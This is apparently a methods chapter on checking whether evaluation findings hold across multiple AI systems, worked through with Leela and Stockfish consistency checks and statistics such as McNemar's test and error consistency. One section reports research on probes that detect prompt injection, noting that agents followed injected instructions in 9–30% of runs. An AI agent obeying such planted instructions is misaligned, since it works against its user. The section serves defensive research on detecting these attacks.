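Shared mistakes also make a second system a poor substitute for ground truth. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, less accurate models scored higher than they should have, because any wrong answers they shared with that model counted as correct.

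### Hidden kinship between chess engines

The Stockfish team was using Leela's data to train its networks long before version 19. In the release note for version 14, the team reported training the engine's network on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated and billions that Stockfish had evaluated. The Leela team had released its data under an open licence and welcomed this use.

Readers of the research could easily have missed the connection. Maharaj and colleagues, who tested Stockfish 14 in 2021, wrote that its type of network learns to predict the output of Stockfish's own handcrafted formula at moderate search depths. This description omits the billions of Leela evaluations.

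Martin and colleagues used Stockfish 15 in their reproduction, and Fluri and colleagues used version 15.1 as their second system. It is unclear from the release notes whether these versions also learned from Leela. The Stockfish team mentioned a new generation of network architecture when it announced version 15, but no training data. For version 15.1, the team wrote only that it had added positions from Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position.

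The developers' commits (records of individual changes) give a clearer answer. A few months before version 15, VandeVondele (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211129-1156*, recorded a network trained on several sets of Leela data and one set of Stockfish data. Between versions 15 and 15.1, a developer submitted Stockfish's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*, with a network trained on the project's previous best dataset, which the developer described as a mix of Leela data and some Stockfish data, and on additional Fischer random positions. In December 2022, just after version 15.1, Xu (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*, still referred to the combined set as the previous best.

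Both releases almost certainly contain networks trained partly on Leela's data. The networks before and after version 15 both learned from Leela, and the Fischer random positions in version 15.1 match the combined dataset. However, none of these commits is for the exact network file that Fluri and colleagues list.

This weakens Stockfish as a test of some rival explanations more than others. Its network may have learned Leela's misjudgements of positions, so finding such a fault in both engines is weaker evidence that it is general. A fault in Leela's search program would not spread through training data. In the earlier Bayesian example, the check had a 0.1 probability of flagging the second engine if the cause was a quirk of the first. If shared training data raises this to 0.5, the probability of a quirk after a flag rises from 0.05 to 0.22, and the probability of a general fault falls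 from 0.47 to 0.39.

The handcrafted formula in version 15.1 avoids this problem because it contains no network, so it is the better second system for testing whether a fault comes from Leela's training data. Fluri and colleagues also tested it. Later releases rely more heavily on Leela. The Stockfish team reported that the training process for version 18 can use over 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data.

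### Measuring similarity by the moves engines choose

When no training records are available, researchers can compare the systems' behaviour. Chess programmers have long done this to detect copied code. Don Dailey, a programmer of Komodo, wrote a tool between 2010 and 2012 that gives two engines the same 8,238 positions and counts how often they choose the same move. Deep search leads good engines to the same moves, which can hide differences in how they evaluate positions. Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, therefore limited each engine to looking one move ahead.

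In a 2019 report on 135 engines, the Rebel site found that engines with no known connection usually chose the same move in 35–40% of positions. Engine authors had agreed to treat 60% as the sign of a derivative, a compromise between those who wanted 55% and those who wanted 65%. To help interpret the scores, Chris Whittington compared releases of Stockfish with each other. Releases one year apart agreed on 74% of moves, releases five years apart on 50%, and releases nine years apart on 39%. A low score therefore does not rule out common descent, since 39% is within the usual range for engines with no known connection.

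In the 2019 report, Houdini 6 agreed with several Stockfish versions on 60–64% of moves, just above the threshold. The Stockfish team later sued ChessBase over Stockfish's software licence, and the settlement treated Houdini 6 as a Stockfish derivative, which is consistent with the method's result. A researcher should check whether engines such as Komodo, Houdini and Gull are related before counting them as three additional systems.

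High scores are harder to interpret without such evidence. Shredder gained 325 rating points between versions 12 and 13, and its agreement with Stockfish rose from about 45% to 65%. Rebel's report suggests that Shredder's programmers borrowed from Stockfish's evaluation. But engines might also become more alike as they improve, as the more accurate language models did.

The choice of positions does not seem to explain the results. Whittington and Schröder repeated the test in *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum* on 160,000 positions, divided evenly between four phases of the game. In every phase, Komodo's agreement with Stockfish again jumped at versions 9 and 10, typically by 15 percentage points.

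The 2019 report tested only engines that used alpha-beta search, and it suggested that neural engines might have a different baseline. Before using the test on Leela and Stockfish, a researcher would need scores for pairs of neural engines known to be unrelated. Agreement on moves also includes agreement on good moves, but agreement on errors matters more for a cross-system check. A researcher could measure agreement on errors directly in endgames that computers have solved.

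### How many systems are enough

Suppose that a researcher draws *n* systems at random from a large population and the method works on all of them. The researcher must have decided beforehand what "works" means, for example that a probe reaches a certain AUROC. If the method works on a share *p* of the population, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

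*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives a bound of 22% for two systems and 91% for 31. Two successes out of two are thus compatible with a method that fails on most systems. To raise the bound above 90%, a researcher needs 29 successes without a failure. With ten systems, a single failure lowers the bound from 74% to 61%.

This calculation assumes that each system is a separate draw, so that success on one says nothing about success on the next. Let each outcome be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between the outcomes on any two systems. The variance of the average outcome contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

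[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = (σ²/*n*) · [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With independent systems, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The correlated sample is therefore as informative about the average as a smaller independent sample of size

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.5, 31 systems count as 31/16, or about two.

| Systems tested | Lower bound if all succeed independently | Effective number at *r* = 0.1 | Effective number at *r* = 0.5 |
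|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 55% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 74% | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 31 | 91% | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 97% | 9.2 | 2.0 |

However many systems the researcher adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.5, 31 systems have an effective number of about 1.9, which gives a bound of about 21%. Thirty-one successes would therefore support roughly the same claim as two independent ones. This bound is approximate because its exact value depends on how the outcomes are related.

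Here *r* describes whether the method succeeds on one system when it succeeds on another. It is not the correlation between the systems' answers, though similar systems will probably tend to give similar results. If the method has succeeded on every system tested, *r* cannot be estimated, because the outcomes do not vary. The researcher can instead check whether related models have similar values on a graded result, such as a probe's AUROC on each model.

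Kim and colleagues showed how much correlation can matter by simulating a hiring market in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, as would happen with only five or six independent firms. Shared errors explain only part of the difference, because some firms had chosen the same model and some applicants were a poor match for the job.

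### Why real samples are not random, and what leaving out a family adds

Researchers choose from the systems they can obtain, run and afford, so they cannot sample at random from all chess engines or all language models. The 2019 similarity report began with around 150 engines and had to exclude some, including those that ignored the depth limit or hid their calculations. It excluded four versions of Rybka partly because they disguised their search depth. Engines that conceal this information may differ from the rest in the very ways that matter to the test. The choice is narrower still for probes, because the researcher needs access to a model's activations.

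Success can also bias the sample, because researchers may tune a method until it works on the models they have, or publish only if it does. A claim may also cover future systems, which nobody can sample yet. The 22% and 91% bounds apply only to systems that resemble the sample, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would still be biased.

Researchers can choose systems from many *families*, meaning groups that share an ancestor, training data or a developer. Suppose that outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 within a family and none between families. Twelve models from one family are then equivalent to about 1.8 independent models, while three families of four are equivalent to 4.8. Adding a fifth model to one of the three families raises the total by less than 0.1, but a model from a new family raises it by 1.

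If a method has settings to tune, the researcher should also test it with one model family left out. For example, if a probing method requires choosing a layer of the network and a threshold, the researcher chooses both using all the other families, measures the result on the family left out, and repeats this for each family. Leaving out a single model would be a weaker test, because other models in its family would still influence the settings. If the method does well when one model is left out but badly when a whole family is, it probably relies on something that models in the same family share.

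Reports should give results for each family, because a method can have a good average and still fail completely on one family. The number of families is also a safer sample size than the number of models for estimating how widely the method works. With no failures across 31 models from five families, counting families gives a cautious lower bound of 55%, compared with 91% from counting models.

Brand names are a poor guide to these families. The Google and Writer models that shared nearly all their errors should count as one family. Stockfish's neural versions belong with Leela if the rival explanation concerns training data, but they can count as a separate family if it concerns search. Even a careful division cannot remove influences that all families share, such as web pages that appear in the training data of most language models.

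## Reusing the same test inputs

The simplest way to test the second system is to give it the same inputs as the first. Fluri and colleagues did this when they gave Stockfish the positions on which they had tested Leela. If the two engines then fail at different rates, differences in the positions cannot be the reason.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares reusing test inputs to giving candidates the same exam. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both sat the same exam, the gap is stronger evidence that their abilities differ. Wang also calculates the benefit for two language models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the analysis ignores that both models were given the same problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage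 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where the gain comes from. If systems A and B answer the same *n* questions with scores *s*_A and *s*_B, the variance of the difference between their averages is

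[Var(*s*_A) + Var(*s*_B) − 2 Cov(*s*_A, *s*_B)] / *n*.

The covariance term would be missing if the systems were tested on separate sets of questions. It is positive whenever the systems tend to do worse on the same questions, so sharing the questions usually makes the comparison more precise without requiring more of them.

### A paired table

In an invented example, a researcher runs a consistency check on two engines with the same 400,000 positions and counts the violations.

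| | Flagged on second engine | Not flagged on second engine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on first engine | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged on first engine | 360 | 399,440 | 399,800 |
| Total | 400 | 399,600 | 400,000 |

The first engine fails on 0.05% of the positions and the second on 0.10%. *McNemar's test* shows whether chance could explain this difference. It uses only the 520 positions that the check flagged on exactly one engine. If the engines had the same underlying failure rate, each of these positions would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The researcher would then expect 260 on each side, with a standard deviation of √520/2 ≈ 11.4. The actual count of 160 for the first engine is almost nine standard deviations too low. With *b* = 160 and *c* = 360, the usual form of the test gives

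(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 200² / 520 ≈ 77.

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When *b* + *c* is below about 25, the researcher should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

Pairing makes little difference to this test. Ignoring it would mean dividing by 200 + 400 = 600 instead of 520, which gives about 67. Pairing reduces the denominator by 2 × 40, Miller's covariance term, which is small because the engines share few failures.

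The count of 40 shared failures is more useful than the two failure rates. If the engines failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 400,000 × 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.2, so there are 200 times as many as chance would produce. This overlap cannot be inferred from the failure rates alone, because they would be the same whether the second engine failed on all 200 of the positions where the first failed or on none of them. If it failed on none, the check might be finding unrelated faults in each engine.

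The researcher can also use the table to decide what to examine next. A quirk of the first engine cannot easily explain the 40 shared failures, so these are the best place to look for a general fault or an effect of limited search. A quirk would show up in the 160 positions flagged only on the first engine. Fluri and colleagues report how often each engine failed, but not how many positions both failed on. They published the positions, so another researcher could rerun the engines and count the shared failures.

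### Measuring the overlap

The share of positions on which the engines agree is a poor measure of overlap. In the example they agree on 99.87% of positions, counting those flagged on both and those flagged on neither, but independent engines with the same failure rates would agree on 99.85%. The error consistency κ, used for language models in the previous section, corrects for agreement expected by chance and is (0.9987 − 0.9985)/(1 − 0.9985) ≈ 0.13 here.

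This looks low, but the highest possible κ here was 0.67, because the first engine fails on only 200 positions and the engines can therefore share at most 200 failures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that κ cannot be high when two systems have very different failure rates. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In the paper's simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, and wider for systems that were nearly always right. When failures are rare, it is therefore better to report the number of shared failures alongside κ.

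Klein and colleagues calculate the interval by *bootstrapping*. The researcher draws 400,000 positions at random from the original 400,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, the interval would run from roughly 28 to 52 shared failures, far above 0.2.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. The networks tended to fail on the same images as one another, whatever their architecture. CORnet-S, one of these networks, has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the network, and some researchers considered it the best available model of primate vision. Its errors were still much like those of ResNet-50, a standard network without such connections. A researcher who had chosen CORnet-S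 as a differently built second system would have had to compare errors image by image to discover how little difference the architecture made.

Systems with similar failure rates can also fail on mostly the same inputs or on almost entirely different ones. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini on the same questions. Their accuracy did not differ significantly under any of the German conditions (McNemar's test), but κ ranged from 0.14 to 0.78. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of similar accuracy, since one interval for the difference extended 25 percentage points either way.

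### Related inputs, random answers and more than two systems

These calculations assume that the inputs are independent. Several positions from the same chess game are not, because an engine that misjudges one will often misjudge the next. Miller found that on DROP, a language-model test which has several questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models on several paraphrases of each question, and allows for the grouping by bootstrapping whole questions with all their paraphrases. A chess researcher can bootstrap whole games in the same way.

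A system that answers partly at random can also give different answers to the same input. If a language model fails a check on one run and passes on the next, some entries in the paired table come from this randomness and would appear even if the second system were a copy of the first. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore includes a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. Fluri and colleagues avoided most of this problem in chess by using settings that made the engines deterministic. When they tested language models on forecasting questions, they repeated the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large violations.

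The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with more than two systems. Six models form 15 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false alarms on average if all six were equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, analysed six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models is better need pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

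### A flaw in the inputs reaches every system

A serious drawback of sharing inputs is that an error in them can look like a fault in every system tested. Suppose that the script for swapping the two sides of a chess position forgets to swap the right to castle, a special move of king and rook. The two positions are then no longer equivalent, and even an engine that scored both perfectly would sometimes fail the test. Testing ten more engines on the same positions would only make the false result look more secure.

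Something similar happened with linear probes for *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's request. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained and tested probes meant to recognise from a model's activations that it has just read such instructions. They used six open models from four families. In the standard test, a probe has to distinguish the moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same conversations. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for every model, with a median of 0.99.

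But the two groups of moments differed in more than the injection. Injections tended to arrive at predictable points in the conversation, and they lengthened the text the agent had just read. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as how many messages came before and how long the latest text was. It used no measurements of the model, yet it scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the standard test for the same applications.

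They then compared each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment of the same task without the injection. The probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, with a range of 0.80 to 0.95 across the six models. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. The probes had learned something about injections, since the seven-number classifier scored only 0.65 to 0.75 on this comparison, but they had learned much less than the standard test suggested.

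The method passed the test on all six models, but a classifier could pass the same test without any access to the model. Comparing results across the six models had not revealed this flaw. If the models were independent, the earlier calculation would give a lower bound of 61% on the share of models for which the method works. The calculation is correct, but "works" here means only that the method passes this test.

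Testing on new inputs of the same kind did not reveal the flaw either. The agents in the test work in four simulated applications, such as banking and travel booking. When Kale and Vishwanath trained the probes on two of these and tested them on the other two, the standard test still gave a score of at least 0.97 for each model. The inputs also differed between the six models, because each agent produced its own conversations, but they all came from the same benchmark and had the same regularities.

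Two easy precautions would have revealed the problem on the first model. One is a baseline that sees the inputs but not the system. If it does nearly as well as the probing method, the test provides little evidence about the system. The other is a matched comparison, in which the inputs differ only in the property of interest. Adding matched examples to the training data also improved the probes. With the same type of classifier, the median share of clean twins flagged fell from 59% to 17%.

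### Inputs selected for the first system's failures

Random testing finds failures slowly when they are rare, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It started from 1,000 random boards without pawns and altered and recombined them over 20 generations, favouring those on which Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the evaluation changed by more than 0.75 on between 0.08% and 0.2% of the boards in each run, compared with 0.01% of random boards.

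This is a good way to find faults in Leela, but it would be unfair to compare Leela with Stockfish on the resulting boards. Suppose the researcher in the invented table had kept only the 200 positions flagged on the first engine and tried the second engine on those. The first engine's failure rate would be 100% by construction, while the second's would be 40 out of 200, or 20%. The second engine would appear to fail one-fifth as often as the first, although it failed twice as often on the full set. This selection would have removed all 360 positions on which only the second engine failed. McNemar's test would not correct the error, because it would give (160 − 0)²/160 = 160, a highly significant result in the wrong direction.

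Some of the 200 positions will also have barely crossed the threshold. If the researcher ran the first engine again with a slightly different search, it would probably pass a few of them. Even a near-copy of the first engine would therefore look better than the original on positions selected in this way.

A selected set can still help show whether the second engine shares the first one's faults. The second engine fails on 20% of the selected positions and on 0.1% of all positions, which is strong evidence that it does. The researcher has to run at least some unselected positions to get the second figure. To compare the engines fairly by searching for failures, they could run an equally long search against each engine and then test each engine on the positions found for the other.

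### Inputs that only look shared

Some tests start from the same input on both systems and then diverge. For the chess rule about an engine's own recommended move, Leela and Stockfish received the same starting positions, but if Leela recommends a rook move and Stockfish a pawn move, the second position in the pair differs between the engines. One of these positions may be harder to judge, so a difference in failure rates could come from the inputs. The forced-move rule avoids this problem because every engine has to play the same move.

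The researcher can record the move each engine recommends and make the paired comparison only on positions where both recommend the same one. These positions may be easier than average, since the best move is more likely to be obvious, so the result might not hold for the rest. Playing Leela's move in Stockfish's test as well would not solve the problem, because if Stockfish scores that move as a mistake, its evaluation should change afterwards and the rule no longer applies.

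Researchers can also end up testing one system on fewer inputs because it needs more computation. Stockfish's handcrafted formula needed so much search to match Leela that Fluri and colleagues ran it on 200,000 positions instead of 400,000. A paired comparison can use only the positions that both engines evaluated.

Two language models can receive the same question in different forms, because chat formats put special markers around each turn of a conversation and these markers differ between developers. Inputs differ even more between agents, because each action affects what the agent reads next. A researcher could replay one recorded conversation to every model, but some models would then be reading about actions they would not have taken.

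### Labels that depend on the system

The same input can test different things in two systems. Suppose a researcher tests whether a probe detects lies by asking a model for the capital of Australia. The answer "Sydney" counts as a lie only if the model has learned that the capital is Canberra, and a second model may not have learned this.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of factual errors, measured how much models differ in which questions they can answer correctly. The researchers asked three models of similar size, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, the same trivia questions six times each, and counted a question as known if all six answers were correct. Each model knew about 66% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset and about a third of those in Natural Questions. The *Jaccard similarity* between two models, which is the number of questions both knew divided by the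 number at least one knew, was around 0.82 for TriviaQA and 0.64 for Natural Questions.

If two models know equally many questions and the Jaccard similarity is *J*, the second model knows a share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the questions the first one knows. For Natural Questions, this is 1.28/1.64, or 78%. A researcher who reused the first model's list of known questions would mislabel about 22% of them for the second model. For TriviaQA, the figure would be about 10%. A lie detector could then do worse on the second model simply because many of the supposed lies were honest mistakes.

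The models differed much more in the mistakes they made despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues produced these mistakes by changing the wording around the question, and the similarity between two models' mistakes was only 0.09 to 0.16. A list of such mistakes from one model would be almost useless as labels for another.

The solution is to use the same questions for both models but create the labels separately for each. The researcher can report each model's result on all the questions with a valid label for that model, and again on only the questions with a valid label for both. The second set allows a paired comparison, but it skews towards well-known facts.

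Some labels avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the model responds. In the prompt-injection study, a moment counted as positive if the agent had just read injected text, whether or not it obeyed. Labels based on whether the injection succeeded would have differed between models, since the agents carried out the injected task in 9% to 30% of runs in the main type of attack. Consistency checks also avoid the problem, since they need no labels.

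### Shared inputs first, then fresh ones

Shared inputs are best for comparing the systems with each other, while fresh inputs can show whether the result depended on the original set. A researcher can use both in this order:

1. Choose the inputs, the threshold and the labelling rule before looking at either system's failures. If the only available inputs are known failures of the first system, use them only to ask whether the second system shares those failures.
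2. Run each system twice on part of the set to see how much it disagrees with itself, and run a baseline that has no access to the system if the method is a probe or another detector.
3. Run both systems on all the shared inputs, fill in the paired table, and calculate intervals by resampling whole games or other groups of related inputs.
4. Draw fresh inputs from a different source, using a rule that does not refer to either system's answers, and run both systems again.

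Bootstrapping cannot replace the last step. It estimates how much the result would vary with other inputs from the same source, but every resampled set contains the same flaws as the original.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example draws 400,000 fresh positions. If nothing has changed and the positions are independent, the first engine's count should usually be within about 40 of the original 200. Counts of 190 for the first engine and 410 for the second would suggest that the original positions were not unusual. If the counts were 60 and 390, the original set probably contained too many of the first engine's failures, perhaps because someone had developed the check on those positions. If both counts fell by 90%, to 20 and 40, the violations would depend heavily on the kind of position, as Martin and colleagues found when they removed the random positions from their Stockfish tests.

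New positions will not reveal a flaw in the code that turns them into tests. If the side-swapping script mishandles castling, it will do so for the new positions too. To find such an error, someone else should write a second version of the script from the rule alone, and the researcher should compare the two versions' output on a few thousand positions before running either engine.

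## A worked case: consistency checks moved from Leela to Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues ran their chess experiments in 2023 on versions of Leela and Stockfish that are now outdated. Their paper gives the inputs, settings and violation rates for both engines, so readers can judge which conclusions about the method the results support.

### The four checks and their inputs

All four checks compare positions that should be worth the same. The forced-move check compares an engine's evaluations before and after the only legal move, and the recommended-move check compares them before and after the move the engine considers best.

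Fluri and colleagues estimate that a correct evaluation can drift by on the order of 1/*N* after a recommended move, where *N* is the number of single moves left in the game. The drift is about 0.01 with 100 moves left and about 0.05 with 20 left, so some of the smallest violations of this rule may not be errors.

The side-swapping check, which the paper calls position mirroring, works on any position. The fourth check, which rotates or reflects the whole board, works only on positions without pawns or castling, because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rooks started. *Leapfrog*, a web page on the symmetry of chess positions, explains that such a position can be laid on the board in eight equivalent ways. Fluri and colleagues applied seven transformations to each board and recorded the largest difference in evaluation.

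Taking the largest difference gives each board at least seven chances to fail, while the other checks give each position only one. If seven comparisons each failed independently 3.2% of the time, about 20% of boards would fail (1 − (1 − 0.032)⁷ ≈ 0.20). An engine's failure rate on this check is therefore not directly comparable with its rates on the other three, but comparing two engines on the same check avoids this problem.

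For the first three checks, the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master-level games. They left out openings and endgames because players and computers have already studied these heavily. The middlegame has no agreed definition, so they required that a position occur after move 15 and have at least ten pieces, more than five of them neither pawns nor kings. Positions without a queen had to have more than six such pieces.

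Boards without pawns are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random for the fourth check. Each board has eight pieces, with the same four for both players. Computers have solved chess exactly for up to seven pieces (Haque, 2021), and *Road to Perfection* uses these solutions to find Leela's mistakes. With one piece fewer on each side, Fluri and colleagues could have looked up the true value of every board and seen which of the conflicting evaluations was wrong.

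### Violations in Leela

Leela searched 400 nodes for each position. At the 0.05 threshold, it failed on 19.5% of the recommended moves, about three times its rate on forced moves. The search method may make forced moves easier. When there is only one legal move, nearly all of the first search already examines the position after it, so the second search looks at mostly the same positions. Before a recommended move, Leela also searches the alternatives.

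Large violations were far rarer. Evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.09% of the boards, 0.03% of the recommended moves and 0.01% of the forced moves, or roughly 180, 120 and 40 cases. Some of these were serious mistakes. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, the estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

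These percentages are winning chances, which are easier to picture than evaluations. An evaluation *q* is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Leela also estimates the probability of a draw, *d*, and since the three probabilities add up to 1, the chance of winning is

P(win) = (*q* + 1 − *d*) / 2.

An evaluation of 0.4 with a 50% chance of a draw therefore means a 45% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing.

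More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. On the recommended-move check, the violation rate fell approximately as a power of the number of nodes. From 100 to 3,200 nodes, violations above 0.05 fell from 31.5% to 6.5%, which gives an exponent of

ln(31.5 / 6.5) / ln(3,200 / 100) ≈ 0.46.

At that rate, Leela needs about 4.6 times as many nodes to halve these violations. Violations above 0.25 fell faster, from 0.5% to 0.03%. Halving those would take 2.3 times as many nodes, although the 0.03% is heavily rounded.

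### Matching the engines' strength

Fluri and colleagues matched Stockfish's playing strength to that of Leela at 400 nodes, using at least 1,000 games and counting a draw as half a point. Stockfish needed 81,000 nodes with its neural network (NNUE), roughly 200 times as many as Leela, and 4.1 million with the handcrafted formula, roughly 10,000 times as many.

A thousand games make this match fairly precise. If half of them are draws and the engines are equally strong, the standard deviation of a single result is √(0.5 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.35 points. The average over 1,000 games has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 points, so an engine that scores exactly half could have a true expected score between 48% and 52%. That margin corresponds to about 15 points on the Elo rating scale, a gap that could hardly explain large differences in consistency.

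The engines are matched only over whole games, however. An engine can make up for weakness in one phase of a game with strength in another, so two engines that each win half their games could still differ greatly on boards with eight pieces and no pawns, which hardly ever occur in those games. To match the engines for the fourth check, the researchers would have had to start the games from such boards.

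### Putting the scores on one scale

Leela's evaluations already run from −1 to 1, but Stockfish reports centipawns, and the same difference in centipawns can mean very different things. Fluri and colleagues point out that scores of −200 and 200 mean a likely loss and a likely win, while 200 and 600, also 400 centipawns apart, both mean a likely win. They therefore used a function built into Stockfish to convert centipawns into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, then subtracted the probability of a loss from that of a win.

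Stockfish's developers fit this function to games that Stockfish plays against itself. The first version used a few million games and took into account the score and how far the game had progressed, according to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020). For version 15.1, which Fluri and colleagues tested, the developers also redefined the score so that 100 centipawns meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, instead of the value of a pawn.

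The curve is logistic. If *v* is the score in hundreds of centipawns and *s* sets how gradually the curve rises, then

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − *v*)/*s*)) and P(loss) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + *v*)/*s*)).

A fit recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives *s* ≈ 0.2. Version 15.1 used different constants, but the newer ones are good enough to show how the conversion works.

| Stockfish score in centipawns | Chance of winning | Evaluation from −1 to 1 |
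|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.00 |
| 50 | 7.5% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 150 | 92.5% | 0.92 |
| 200 | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| 600 | 100% | 1.00 |

The curve is nearly flat around 0, very steep around 100 and flat again from about 200. If Stockfish scores two equivalent positions at 0 and 20 centipawns, the converted evaluations differ by less than 0.02 and the pair passes at every threshold. If the scores are 90 and 110, also 20 centipawns apart, the evaluations differ by about 0.25, five times the lowest threshold. The number of violations therefore depends partly on how many positions lie on the steep part of the curve.

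After the conversion, both engines' evaluations ran from −1 to 1, but they didn't mean the same thing. Leela gives exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish's function gives 1 as soon as the score is high enough, which happens much sooner. Fluri and colleagues warn that this inflates the differences between Stockfish's evaluations and rules out a direct comparison with Leela's. They also see Stockfish's many differences above 0.75 as a sign that its win probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often it won.

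The search limit probably made the calibration worse. According to Stockfish's documentation for version 15.1, the win curves come from games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds a move, which allows far more search than 81,000 nodes a move. A lead that almost always wins with that much search will win less reliably with 81,000 nodes, so the function probably overstates the tested version's chance of winning from such a lead.

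The conversion can also hide violations because it approaches certainty early. If Leela gives 0.80 and 0.95 to two equivalent boards, the difference counts as a violation at the 0.1 threshold. Stockfish might score the same boards at 250 and 400 centipawns, but both scores would convert to 1.00, so the check would miss the violation. The conversion enlarges disagreements about who is winning and shrinks those about the size of a winning advantage.

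A researcher could build a fairer scale from game results. They would set each engine to the node limit used in the checks, have it play many games against the same opponent from a wide range of positions, and record its average result for each evaluation. If positions that Stockfish evaluates at 0.9 and positions that Leela evaluates at 0.7 both lead to an average result of 0.7, the researcher would treat both evaluations as 0.7 when counting violations. Pawnless boards would need separate games, because the same evaluation may lead to different results there.

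### The order of the checks changes

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each engine exceeded two of the six thresholds.

| Check | Leela, above 0.05 | Stockfish with network, above 0.05 | Stockfish with formula, above 0.05 | Leela, above 0.25 | Stockfish with network, above 0.25 | Stockfish with formula, above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced move | 6.3% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
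| Recommended move | 19.5% | 25.6% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Side-swapping | 0.4% | 25.0% | 16.4% | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

All three versions broke all four rules, but on different kinds of position. At the 0.05 threshold, Leela did by far its best on side-swapping, while Stockfish with its network did almost its worst, failing about 60 times as often as Leela. Leela did worse than Stockfish when the board was rotated or reflected, failing on 20.2% of boards compared with 7.5%.

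Different scales cannot explain the side-swapping result. The recommended-move check used the same kind of master-game positions and the same conversion, but the two engines' rates were similar, at 19.5% and 25.6%. If the conversion alone had inflated Stockfish's rate sixtyfold on the side-swapping check, it should have had a large effect on the recommended-move check too.

The way Leela's network receives a position is a more likely explanation. According to a reply in *Input planes for neural network* (2020), a discussion among Leela users, the network always receives the board as if White were to move, and the program switches the sides when it is Black's turn. A position and its side-swapped version therefore give the network almost identical inputs. They may still differ slightly, because in the code of lczerolens, a software library for working with Leela's networks, the input includes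 a layer that marks whether Black is to move. This could account for some of the remaining 0.4%, if the tested network used such a layer.

For Leela, side-swapping is a weak test of how well the network understands chess, because the program removes most of the difference between the two positions before the network evaluates them. In Stockfish, the same inputs mainly test the search. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* explains that a score computed without any search should be the same for both positions unless the program has a bug, but that the search may consider the moves in a different order and so reach a different result.

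Stockfish also failed the side-swapping and recommended-move checks at nearly equal rates, 25.0% and 25.6% with the network and 16.4% and 17.0% with the formula. The checks are quite different, but both make Stockfish search for the value of a position twice under slightly different conditions. The similar rates suggest that they may largely measure the same instability in its search.

Leela has no such shortcut for rotated boards. Its network learned from games, in which pawns move in one direction and the king usually stands near its own edge of the board. It could therefore evaluate two orientations of the same pawnless position differently.

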